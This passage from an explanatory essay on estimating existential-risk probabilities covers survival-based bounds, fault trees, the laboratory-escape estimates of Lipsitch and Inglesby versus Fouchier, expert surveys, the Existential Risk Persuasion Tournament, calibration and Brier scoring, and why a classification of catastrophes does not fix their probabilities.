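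They also cite archaeological evidence. Artwork and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but only became widespread in Europe and Western Asia about 45,000 years ago. If some communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timetable was probably not fixed. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns art and tools rather than science, but it counts against the models in which the bias is severe, those with a fixed or nearly fixed timetable.

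### Why the bound says nothing about new technologies

People 100,000 years ago faced asteroids and volcanoes but not nuclear weapons, so their survival is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons. The formula gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear test if the annual extinction risk is 1 in 35. That is a loose upper bound, and almost every seriously proposed estimate falls below it.

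Modern conditions can also make a natural hazard worse. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the bound leaves out how such threats interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this limitation but point out that, given the bound, anyone who thinks natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times on the strictest bound.

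Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but they call this part far more speculative. They quote President Kennedy's odds for nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound. Kennedy's odds are one man's judgement and the one-in-a-thousand figure is a supposition, so only the bound comes from the 200,000 years of data.

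### Extrapolating from smaller events

If the record has many small events but no large ones, an analyst can fit a curve to the small events and extend it to estimate the frequency of large ones. Beard and colleagues cite researchers who have done this for deaths from biological attacks, for solar storms and for influenza pandemics. The researchers studying biological attacks and solar storms assumed a power law, in which the frequency of events at least as large as x is proportional to x^(−a).

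The estimate depends heavily on the exponent a. Suppose attacks that kill at least a thousand people happen once a decade, and we want to estimate how often attacks kill at least a billion, a million times as many. If a is 0.5, the larger attacks are a thousand times rarer and happen once in 10,000 years. If a is 1, they happen once in 10 million years. There may be too few smaller attacks to show which exponent is right. Even if there are enough, an attack that could kill a billion people might work in a completely different way, in which case the curve need not apply.

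Solar storms illustrate the difficulty. The geophysicist Jeffrey Love compared his estimate for a storm as strong as the 1859 Carrington event with that of another researcher, Pete Riley. According to Beard and colleagues, Love concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

Near misses can add data. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.004 probability of striking each year, there is a 67% chance that none will strike in a century, and an analyst with data from only that century might underestimate the danger. Beard and colleagues suggest also counting the asteroids that passed close by. Other researchers have similarly counted false alarms and crises to study nuclear war.

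### Chains, fault trees and Bayesian networks

For an event without precedent, analysts can sometimes find precedents for the steps that lead to it. They then multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of each later step given the ones before it. Martin Hellman used a chain of four events to estimate the risk of nuclear war from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a chain of conditions to estimate the risk from AI.

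In a fault tree, the analyst writes the failure at the top, lists the ways it could happen below, and works down to causes that are easier to assess. At an "and" gate every cause must be present, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. At an "or" gate one cause is enough, and adding the probabilities is roughly correct if the causes are rare. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built a fault tree for an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Baum and two colleagues later extended it to all the important scenarios for nuclear war between any states, but did not give an overall probability.

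Multiplying probabilities at an "and" gate is valid only if the causes are independent. Two alarms that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if they fail independently, but close to 10% of the time if the usual reason is a power cut that disables both. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. Arrows run from each event to the events it influences, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that lead to it. Filling in these tables takes a lot of knowledge, and when evidence is thin the result depends heavily on the modeller's priors. Beard and colleagues thought the method very promising but found that nobody had yet applied it directly to existential risk.

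### Two estimates of a laboratory escape

Some virologists alter bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, to learn how a pandemic might begin. An infected laboratory worker could start one. Beard and colleagues point to two estimates of this risk that differ by over seven orders of magnitude, although both are built from the same two probabilities, that a worker is infected and that the infection then spreads.

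Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used American accident reports to estimate the chance of a laboratory infection. High-containment laboratories (biosafety level 3) had reported 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They then used models in which 5% to 60% of such infections spread widely. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this research. Such a pandemic would kill between 20 million and 1.6 billion people, according to the corrected figures in their *Erratum* (2015).

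Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does this research at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) with a calculation for his own laboratory. He put the risk at no more than 3 in a trillion per person per year. With ten people in the laboratory, that is less than one escape in 33 billion years.

The two calculations differ in these inputs:

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction in risk |
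|---|---|---|---|
| Infections on record | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | No viral infections, so fewer than 1 in 70,000 person-years, for ten people | 14 times |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | No adjustment | Assumed to make infection ten times less likely | 10 times |
| Vaccination of staff | No adjustment | 65% effective | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No adjustment | 80% effective | 5 times |
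| Virus shed by a treated worker | No adjustment | Assumed to be a hundredth of the usual amount | 100 times |
| Quarantine | No adjustment | One contact or none instead of about 100 | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | No adjustment | Assumed to halve the spread | 2 times |

Together, these reductions lower Fouchier's estimate by a factor of about 40 million. The accident record, which both sides use, accounts for a factor of only 14, and the published figures for vaccines and antivirals account for about another 14. The remaining factor of 200,000 comes from the other four rows, where Fouchier had some supporting evidence but had to assume the size of the effect.

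Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) challenges nearly every row. They call the factor of 10 for better equipment arbitrary. They object that zero infections in n years doesn't show that the rate is below 1/n. The usual 95% limit is 3/n, because at that rate the chance of a clean record is e^(−3), or 5%, by the same formula as for human survival. Many workers in the original accident data were already vaccinated against the organisms they handled, so adjusting for vaccination partly double-counts it. They think drugs and vaccines would reduce the amount of virus a worker passes on by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100.

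Their most damaging objection concerns unnoticed infections. A worker who doesn't know about an exposure neither takes antivirals nor goes into quarantine. Fouchier's figures for these two measures imply a 500-fold reduction, but if one infection in a hundred went unnoticed, the reduction could not be more than 100-fold, however good the drugs and quarantine were. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had taken dangerous material out of the high-containment laboratory, believing it was harmless. Even the best safety cabinets in that laboratory would not have protected the people who received the material.

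Fouchier's figure therefore seems far too low, but the range of 0.01% to 0.1% may not be right for his laboratory either. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that range as an average for American laboratories, and they agree that a risk assessment should give some credit for extra precautions. They leave impartial assessors to decide how much.

### Individual judgement

An expert can also weigh the evidence informally and give a number. Bostrom's 25% is an estimate of this kind, and so is Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins compare Ord's estimate with the view of two other researchers that extinction from this cause is extremely unlikely. Beard and colleagues mention authors who present considerable evidence about climate change or asteroids before giving a probability, but who use no specific method to derive the probability from that evidence.

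Assessors can make their reasoning visible by splitting the risk into mutually exclusive threats and judging each one, or by stating how far each piece of evidence should shift the answer. They can also imagine one extinction scenario after another and estimate what share of all possible futures these scenarios represent. Beard and colleagues found no good example of any of these techniques in the existential-risk literature, although all three involve little more than writing down one's assumptions.

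### Surveys and structured elicitation

Asking many experts may cancel out individual errors if the experts don't share them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% probability to human extinction or an equally bad outcome from advanced AI. These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of the probability of extinction.

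Multiplying the median answers to separate survey questions can give a different result from taking the median of each expert's overall estimate. Suppose three experts give 90%, 50% and 10% for the arrival of superintelligence, and 1%, 50% and 90% respectively for extinction if it arrives. The median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying these medians gives an overall risk of 25%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

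Structured methods are meant to improve experts' estimates before anyone averages them. In a Delphi study, experts get anonymous feedback that includes each other's reasons. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts argue directly and then give their final estimates anonymously. Beard and colleagues also describe interviews in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many at first denied that this could happen. He asked for a fundamental reason why not, then had them think through what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, and now gave the reason that public health measures would always stop it in time.

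Structure alone doesn't make probability estimates traceable. Pamlin and Armstrong assessed a range of global risks through a literature review, workshops and individual judgements, but did not collect estimates over several rounds. Beard and colleagues criticise their report for lacking a transparent method of arriving at the probabilities, and suggest using Delphi or IDEA if it is ever updated.

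### How Beard and colleagues rate the methods

Beard and colleagues judged each method by four criteria: rigour (how well it uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles and reports what is unknown), accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it), and utility (how much its results help with policy and communication). They describe their ratings as informal.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
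|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
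| Weighted surveys | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method is best on every criterion. Adapting large models, such as those of the climate or asteroid orbits, scores highest for rigour and utility, but few groups working on existential risk have the skills to do this.

Surveys score higher for rigour than extrapolation from historical data because Beard and colleagues define rigour partly as access to a broad range of information and expertise, which a survey has and a single curve doesn't. Their ranking therefore doesn't measure how much a method depends on observation. It also rates each method as a whole, and the natural-extinction bound, which they place among the simple models, is more careful about uncertainty than a "low" would suggest.

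The analytical arguments at the top of the table use hardly any data. One version of the doomsday argument rests on the assumption that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in humanity's total lifespan. There is then a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last 2.5%, which would leave less than 1/39 of the time already past, or about 5,100 years for a species 200,000 years old. Another version gives a 20% chance of extinction within the next century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also start from 200,000 years of survival, but they use it to exclude high extinction rates and assume nothing about where the present falls in human history.

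### Placing a published figure

Probability estimates vary in how empirical they are. One test is how the number would have changed if the observations had been different. If *Homo sapiens* turned out to be twice as old, the bound on natural extinction would be half as high. Another infection in the American accident reports would raise Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate by a quarter but would not change Fouchier's factors of 100. Ord might well revise his estimate for engineered pandemics in response to new evidence, but no published rule determines by how much.

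Four questions help to place any figure: which event does it describe, over which period, from which data, and with which assumptions?

| Figure | Event | Period | Data | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 870,000 (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues) | Extinction from natural causes | One year | The genus *Homo* has survived for 2 million years | Natural risk has not risen, and the species shares the rate of its genus |
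| 1 in 120,000 (Ord) | Impact of an asteroid over 1 km, which people might survive | The coming century | Known paths of 95% of such asteroids | How many others there are |
| 0.01% to 0.1% (Lipsitch and Inglesby) | A pandemic, but not extinction | One year in one laboratory | 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | The average applies, and 5% to 60% of infections spread |
| 1 in 30 (Ord) | Extinction through an engineered pandemic, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report it | The coming century | No single data set | Ord's overall judgement |

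A difference in period alone can make a comparison wrong by a factor of a hundred. Ord's figure of 1 in 30 is for a century, while the natural bound of 1 in 870,000 is for one year. Over a century, the bound comes to about 1 in 8,700, so Ord's figure is about 290 times as high. Without the conversion, it would look 29,000 times as high.

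## What calibration means and why it is hard to test for extinction

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability p happen about a share p of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single forecast of a 30% chance of rain, followed by rain, shows almost nothing about calibration. If there were 3,000 planets just like Earth, an observer could test Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of extinction through an engineered pandemic the same way, by waiting a century and counting the extinctions. About 100 would support the estimate, and 2 or 900 would count heavily against it.

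People also use "calibrated" as general praise for careful numbers, which runs together several different qualities. One of these is accuracy, or how close the forecasts come to the outcomes. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Write o = 1 if an event happens and o = 0 if it doesn't. A forecast p then scores (p − o)², and a set of N forecasts gets the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²

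Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days in some town, and three people forecast the rain:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% every day | Rain on 60 of 200 days | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% on 50 days, 10% on the other 150 | Rain on 45 of the 50 and 15 of the 150 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Carla | 100% on Ben's 50 days, 0% on the other 150 | As for Ben | No | 0.10 |

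Anna knows only how often it rains there, so her forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. Ben is equally well calibrated and much more accurate, because he can tell wet days from dry ones. Carla is certain every day but wrong on 10% of days, so she isn't calibrated, but she is more accurate than Anna.

Precision is how finely a forecaster states a number. A forecast of 31.7% is more precise than "about 30%", but may be less accurate. Confidence is how sure the forecaster is that the evidence supports the number. Most people would be highly confident in giving 50% to heads on a fair coin, and much less confident in giving 50% to one of two tennis players they had never heard of. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses terms such as "likely" to express probability, and separate levels of confidence to express how good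 the evidence is and how far experts agree on it. Beard and colleagues recommend that people who study existential risk do the same.

Confusing confidence with probability can cause very large errors. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines a man called Ed who is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption within 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure either way, so he says 5%. That is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. Ed gave a high probability because he knew little, when he should have just had low confidence in his number.

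Internal consistency means that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives 70% to rain tomorrow and 50% to a dry day has made a mistake, and we can tell before tomorrow because the two should add up to 100%. But consistent probabilities can still be inaccurate, as they would be if someone in the Sahara forecast a 99% chance of rain and a 1% chance of a dry day every day.

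### What survival can show

Suppose one forecaster gives extinction this year a probability of 1% and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.01² = 0.0001 and 0.001² = 0.000001. The first forecast was ten times the second, but the scores differ by only 0.000099. The scores for a 30% and a 30.02% forecast of rain would differ by about as much if the day stayed dry.

The Brier score gives forecasters only a very weak reason to be honest at these probabilities. Someone who believes the probability is q but reports p can expect a score that is worse by (p − q)². Reporting 0.1% while believing 1% therefore worsens the expected score by only 0.000081. A forecaster who wants to look level-headed, or to raise the alarm, can misreport their belief with almost no penalty.

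Estimates of small probabilities can be tested when there are enough events. If 1,000 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the probability that at most one happens is about 1 in 2,000. If each has a 0.1% chance, that probability is 74%. An insurer can run this test on house fires, but nobody can run it on human extinction because there is no large set of such events to count.

Waiting longer adds evidence only slowly. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 90%. A century of survival therefore favours the lower figure by about 2.5 to 1, and an analyst who had thought the two equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 71%. It would take roughly 510 years of survival to favour the lower figure by 100 to 1.

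Nobody could record the outcome of an extinction forecast that came true, so every extinction forecast that is ever scored will cover a period that people survived. On such a record, a forecast of zero always gets the best score. Some forecasters do predict zero. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the forecasting tournament described next, found that zeros made up 3% to 6% of each of four sets of extinction forecasts, and that most of them came from people with strong forecasting records.

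Prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of an event, have the same difficulty. Beard and colleagues describe a question about human extinction on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The platform cannot reward anyone who correctly predicts extinction, so it asks users to take part "in good faith". One proposed remedy is a market in something that would help people survive a catastrophe, such as places in shelters. Its prices might reveal how great buyers think the danger is, although a shelter place is worth most in disasters that some people survive.

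### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, a research group tried to get better long-range forecasts by paying people who disagreed to argue with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the main results. The 169 participants were experts on subjects such as nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

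Participants forecast dozens of near-term developments as well as disasters up to 2100. Since nobody could score the long-range answers, the institute tested bonus payments for writing persuasive reasons and for predicting other participants' forecasts, both of which it could judge at the time. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, explains that "extinction" questions asked about the end of humanity, and "catastrophe" questions asked about the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

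| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The institute reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. As a ratio, the gap on extinction is almost the same for both. AI experts gave an estimate about eight times as high as the superforecasters', and nuclear experts gave one about seven times as high. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that the disagreement was partly about how fragile humanity is in general and only partly about the details of each danger.

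Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of discussion between the two sides hardly changed anyone's mind. They would find this puzzling if the participants had been ideal Bayesian reasoners weighing faint evidence about a distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon show them to be wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues note that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried others were.

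Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had more mundane explanations. One recalled working in a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Readers also pointed to differences in who took part and who dropped out. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about existential risk is common in that movement. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. The expert median may therefore partly reflect which experts signed up and stayed, though these explanations don't establish which group's forecasts were more accurate.

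For a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute picked 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The first figure is about 167 times the second, but if no such catastrophe has happened by 2100, that outcome will favour the sceptics' estimate by only about 1.25 to 1.

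### Scoring the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily explain. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

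The similar totals conceal different mistakes. Superforecasters did worse on AI, where both groups had expected slower progress. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened on three tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
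| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One surprise doesn't prove bad calibration, since about one in 43 of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% will happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the four outcomes were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But faster progress in AI would raise all four results together, so they clearly weren't independent, and the table shows something closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Likewise, 38 questions amount to fewer than 38 independent tests.

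On climate technology, the experts missed by more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million, and the median expert 0.60 million.

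Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but this still did not beat trend extrapolation. The success of the "no change" rule shows a problem with using track records to test forecasts of extinction. A rule that always predicts human survival would be right every year until humans went extinct, when nobody would be left to record the error.

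The institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so short-run accuracy gives little reason to favor either the worried or the unworried participants. This doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-range forecasting, because nobody yet knows which long-range forecasts were right. The institute expects to learn more when the next questions resolve in 2030, and it planned the tournament so that it could also compare accuracy in 2050.

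### Forecasts from the 2026 panel

Since then the institute has set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it surveys repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that again defined a catastrophe by the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, this time caused by AI. The median expert gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress in AI up to 2030:

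| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Survivors could record a catastrophe of this kind, which removes one obstacle to scoring, but the others remain. The estimates are low probabilities for a single event, and at most one of the two columns can be tested because progress cannot be both slow and rapid.

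Other questions in the survey are easier to score. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. In both groups, the median forecast was a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this as a restriction on initial release, because the company had already released the models. Without an exact definition, forecasters on either side could have claimed that the event proved them right.

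Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of whether, and when, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median year is 2050. Researchers can score these forecasts by polling the panel, although the poll will measure expert opinion and not the machines themselves. They could not use a poll to score forecasts of extinction.

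### Averages of widely scattered answers

The medians don't show how widely the estimates vary. titotal shows a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. When estimates vary this much, the result depends heavily on how the analyst combines them. If nine experts say one in a million and a tenth says 1 in 10, the median is one in a million and the mean is about 1%. In the four sets of tournament forecasts analysed in *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, the highest of the usual kinds of average was between 12 and 179 times the lowest.

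More experts may not solve this problem. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors appeared to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Cooke also uses simulated data to show that averages of samples from fat-tailed distributions may never converge, however many answers the analyst collects. The tournament's median did improve on individual forecasts, but a median is much less sensitive to extreme answers than a mean.

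### Weighting experts by test questions

In Roger Cooke's "classical" approach to combining expert estimates, experts answer the questions of interest and also test questions whose answers the analyst knows or can easily find out. Those who come closer to the truth on the test questions get more weight in the final average. If one expert puts a risk at 1% and another at 10%, a simple average gives 5.5%. If the first earns a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the weighted average is 2.8%. Beard and colleagues cite multiple studies in which this method predicted better than simple averaging.

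They doubt that Cooke's method suits existential risk. Test questions can measure skill at ordinary predictions, and an analyst could weight AI experts by their success in predicting short-term milestones. But there is no obvious way to find out how that skill relates to skill at predicting unprecedented events decades ahead. Even superforecasters were significantly less accurate on questions more than 12 months ahead, and the tournament's extinction questions extended 78 years ahead. The tournament's results also suggest that Cooke's weights might have changed the extinction estimates little, since forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to the size of their long-term estimates.

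The alternatives have their own weaknesses. Experts can rate each other, but their ratings may reflect reputation more than skill. An analyst can also ask the same question twice and give more weight to experts whose answers are stable. Bamber and Aspinall did something similar when they asked experts about sea-level rise two years apart and forbade them to look up their earlier answers. But an expert's answer might change either because they were guessing or because they had learned something in the meantime.

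### Checks that work without an outcome

An estimate that cannot be tested against events can still be checked for consistency with the forecaster's other estimates. For example, extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100, and no single cause can be more likely than all causes together. The 2026 panel passes at least the second check. Under rapid progress, its median expert gave 10% to an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and 15% to a catastrophe from any cause. These checks catch careless answers, but they cannot settle most of the dispute between the two camps on AI, whose estimates of 20% and 0.12% can each belong to a consistent set of beliefs.

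Near-term indicators can give more evidence about which side is right if the two sides disagree about them. Beard and colleagues suggest prediction markets on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit or a non-state group detonating a nuclear weapon. One question in the tournament is whether Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts' figure by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by about 1.1 to 1. Either result will concern the arrival of AGI, and a forecaster could be right about that but wrong about whether AGI kills anybody.

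Good indicators are also scarce. The institute found that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. When both sides expect the same events, those events cannot show who is right about what comes afterwards. The institute has since worked on ways to generate more informative questions, using AI risk as a case study.

Finally, forecasters can publish their reasoning. In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He explained that he had given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of a series of stages. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. Trump's win alone could not show what had gone wrong, since 2% events do happen. But because Silver had published his steps, titotal could point to a likely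 fault in them, which is that a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages probably has better than even odds in the later ones. Anyone who builds an extinction estimate from several steps can make the same mistake, and readers can look for it only if they can see the steps.

Training also helps. Beard and colleagues report that a few hours with freely available tools are enough to teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, though few people who publish existential-risk estimates say they have had such training. A forecaster who does well on hundreds of scorable questions can be called calibrated on questions like those, but whether they are also calibrated on extinction is a further judgement that can't be made from the score alone. A classification such as "malicious, cascading, vector" can't be calibrated at all, because it describes a way for humanity to die without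 giving a probability to compare with what happens.

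## Why a classification does not fix probabilities

A label such as "malicious, cascading, vector" contains no probability, but perhaps an analyst could work one out from the scheme as a whole, using the number of classes or the way they fit together. A short argument shows that this can't be done without further information:

1. A classification divides possibilities into classes.
2. If the classification is a partition, any non-negative numbers that add up to one can serve as the probabilities of its classes without contradiction.
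3. So the division alone does not select any particular set of probabilities.

The second step follows from the rules of probability, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists them: no probability is negative, the probability of all possibilities together is 1, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Weisberg (2021) points out in *Notes to Formal Epistemology* that the addition rule then also holds for any finite number of mutually exclusive events.

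Write C_1, …, C_n for the classes and p_1, …, p_n for any non-negative numbers that add up to one. An analyst can define the probability of every combination of classes by addition, for example:

P(C_1 or C_3) = p_1 + p_3

No such sum is negative, the sum over all the classes is 1, and the probabilities of combinations with no class in common simply add up. The rules therefore hold whichever numbers the analyst started with. Suppose three people divide up the possibilities for the coming century, counting an extinction as natural only if people did nothing to cause it:

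| Analyst | Natural extinction | Human-caused extinction | No extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.01% | 0.09% | 99.9% |
| Emil | 0.1% | 20% | 79.9% |
| Farah | 90% | 5% | 5% |

All three assignments are consistent. Farah's figures are absurd given how long humanity has survived, but the evidence for that is the fossil record, and the classification fits her figures as well as Dora's. Some assignments are therefore more reasonable than others, but the reasons for preferring one must come from outside the classification. This is why Kaplan and Garrick's triplets need a separate entry for probability. If the classes overlap, theassignments are even less constrained, because the probabilities no longer have to add up to one.

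### Equal shares for equal ignorance

Someone who knows of no reason to favour one class over another might give them all the same probability, a rule called the principle of indifference. It was formerly called the "principle of insufficient reason", and according to Weisberg, the economist John Maynard Keynes renamed it in 1921 to avoid the impression of arbitrariness.

If the principle worked for catastrophes, a classification would fix probabilities after all, since n classes would get 1/n each. The trouble is that the answer depends on how the analyst draws up the list. Suppose we want the probability that natural causes are to blame if humanity goes extinct. To keep things simple, pretend that asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics are the only natural causes:

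| Classes on the list | Probability of a natural cause |
|---|---|
| Natural, human-caused | 1/2 |
| Asteroid, supervolcano, natural pandemic, human-caused | 3/4 |
| Natural, nuclear war, engineered pandemic, AI, other human cause | 1/5 |
| The seven origins of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | 1/7 |

The evidence about asteroids and AI is the same in every row. Two people who share all their evidence will therefore disagree if they apply the principle of indifference to different lists.

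A defender of the principle could answer that only one of these lists is the right one to use, which is a good answer for dice. Someone who divides the outcomes of a roll into "six" and "not six" shouldn't give each a half, because a die has six faces and swapping any two makes no difference to how it rolls. The equal probabilities of the faces therefore come from knowledge about the die. An asteroid strike and a nuclear war are not interchangeable in this way, and neither are the categories "natural" and "human-caused", so there is no comparable reason to prefer one list.

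Another defence treats equal shares as a starting point that evidence will correct. This works when there is plenty of evidence, but when evidence is thin the starting point still affects the result. It did so for the two analysts who drew different conclusions from humanity's survival record. Both began with equal shares, but one treated all rates of natural extinction as equally likely, while the other treated each tenfold range of rates as equally likely.

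Equal shares can also conflict badly with what we know. Applying the principle to the three classes in Dora, Emil and Farah's table gives natural extinction a probability of 1/3 this century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the true annual rate is unlikely to exceed 1 in 87,000, and 1/3 is about 290 times the risk that rate implies over a century.

### What causal structure adds

Classes of catastrophe are not just names on a list, because some events cause others, and this does limit their probabilities. An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, distinguishes disasters that need several conditions at once (conjunctive) from disasters that any one of several conditions can cause (disjunctive). A conjunctive disaster cannot be more likely than any of its conditions, and a disjunctive disaster cannot be less likely than any of them. Real disasters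 can combine the two, as in this formula:

D = (C_1 and C_2) or C_3

Suppose extinction follows if a nuclear war (C_1) coincides with a shortage of stored food (C_2), or if terrorists release a sufficiently deadly virus (C_3). If the probabilities of the three conditions are 50%, 40% and 10%, the probability of extinction is between 10% and 50%. It is at least 10% because the virus alone would be enough. It is at most 50% because the war and the shortage have at most a 40% chance of coinciding, and the virus can add no more than 10%.

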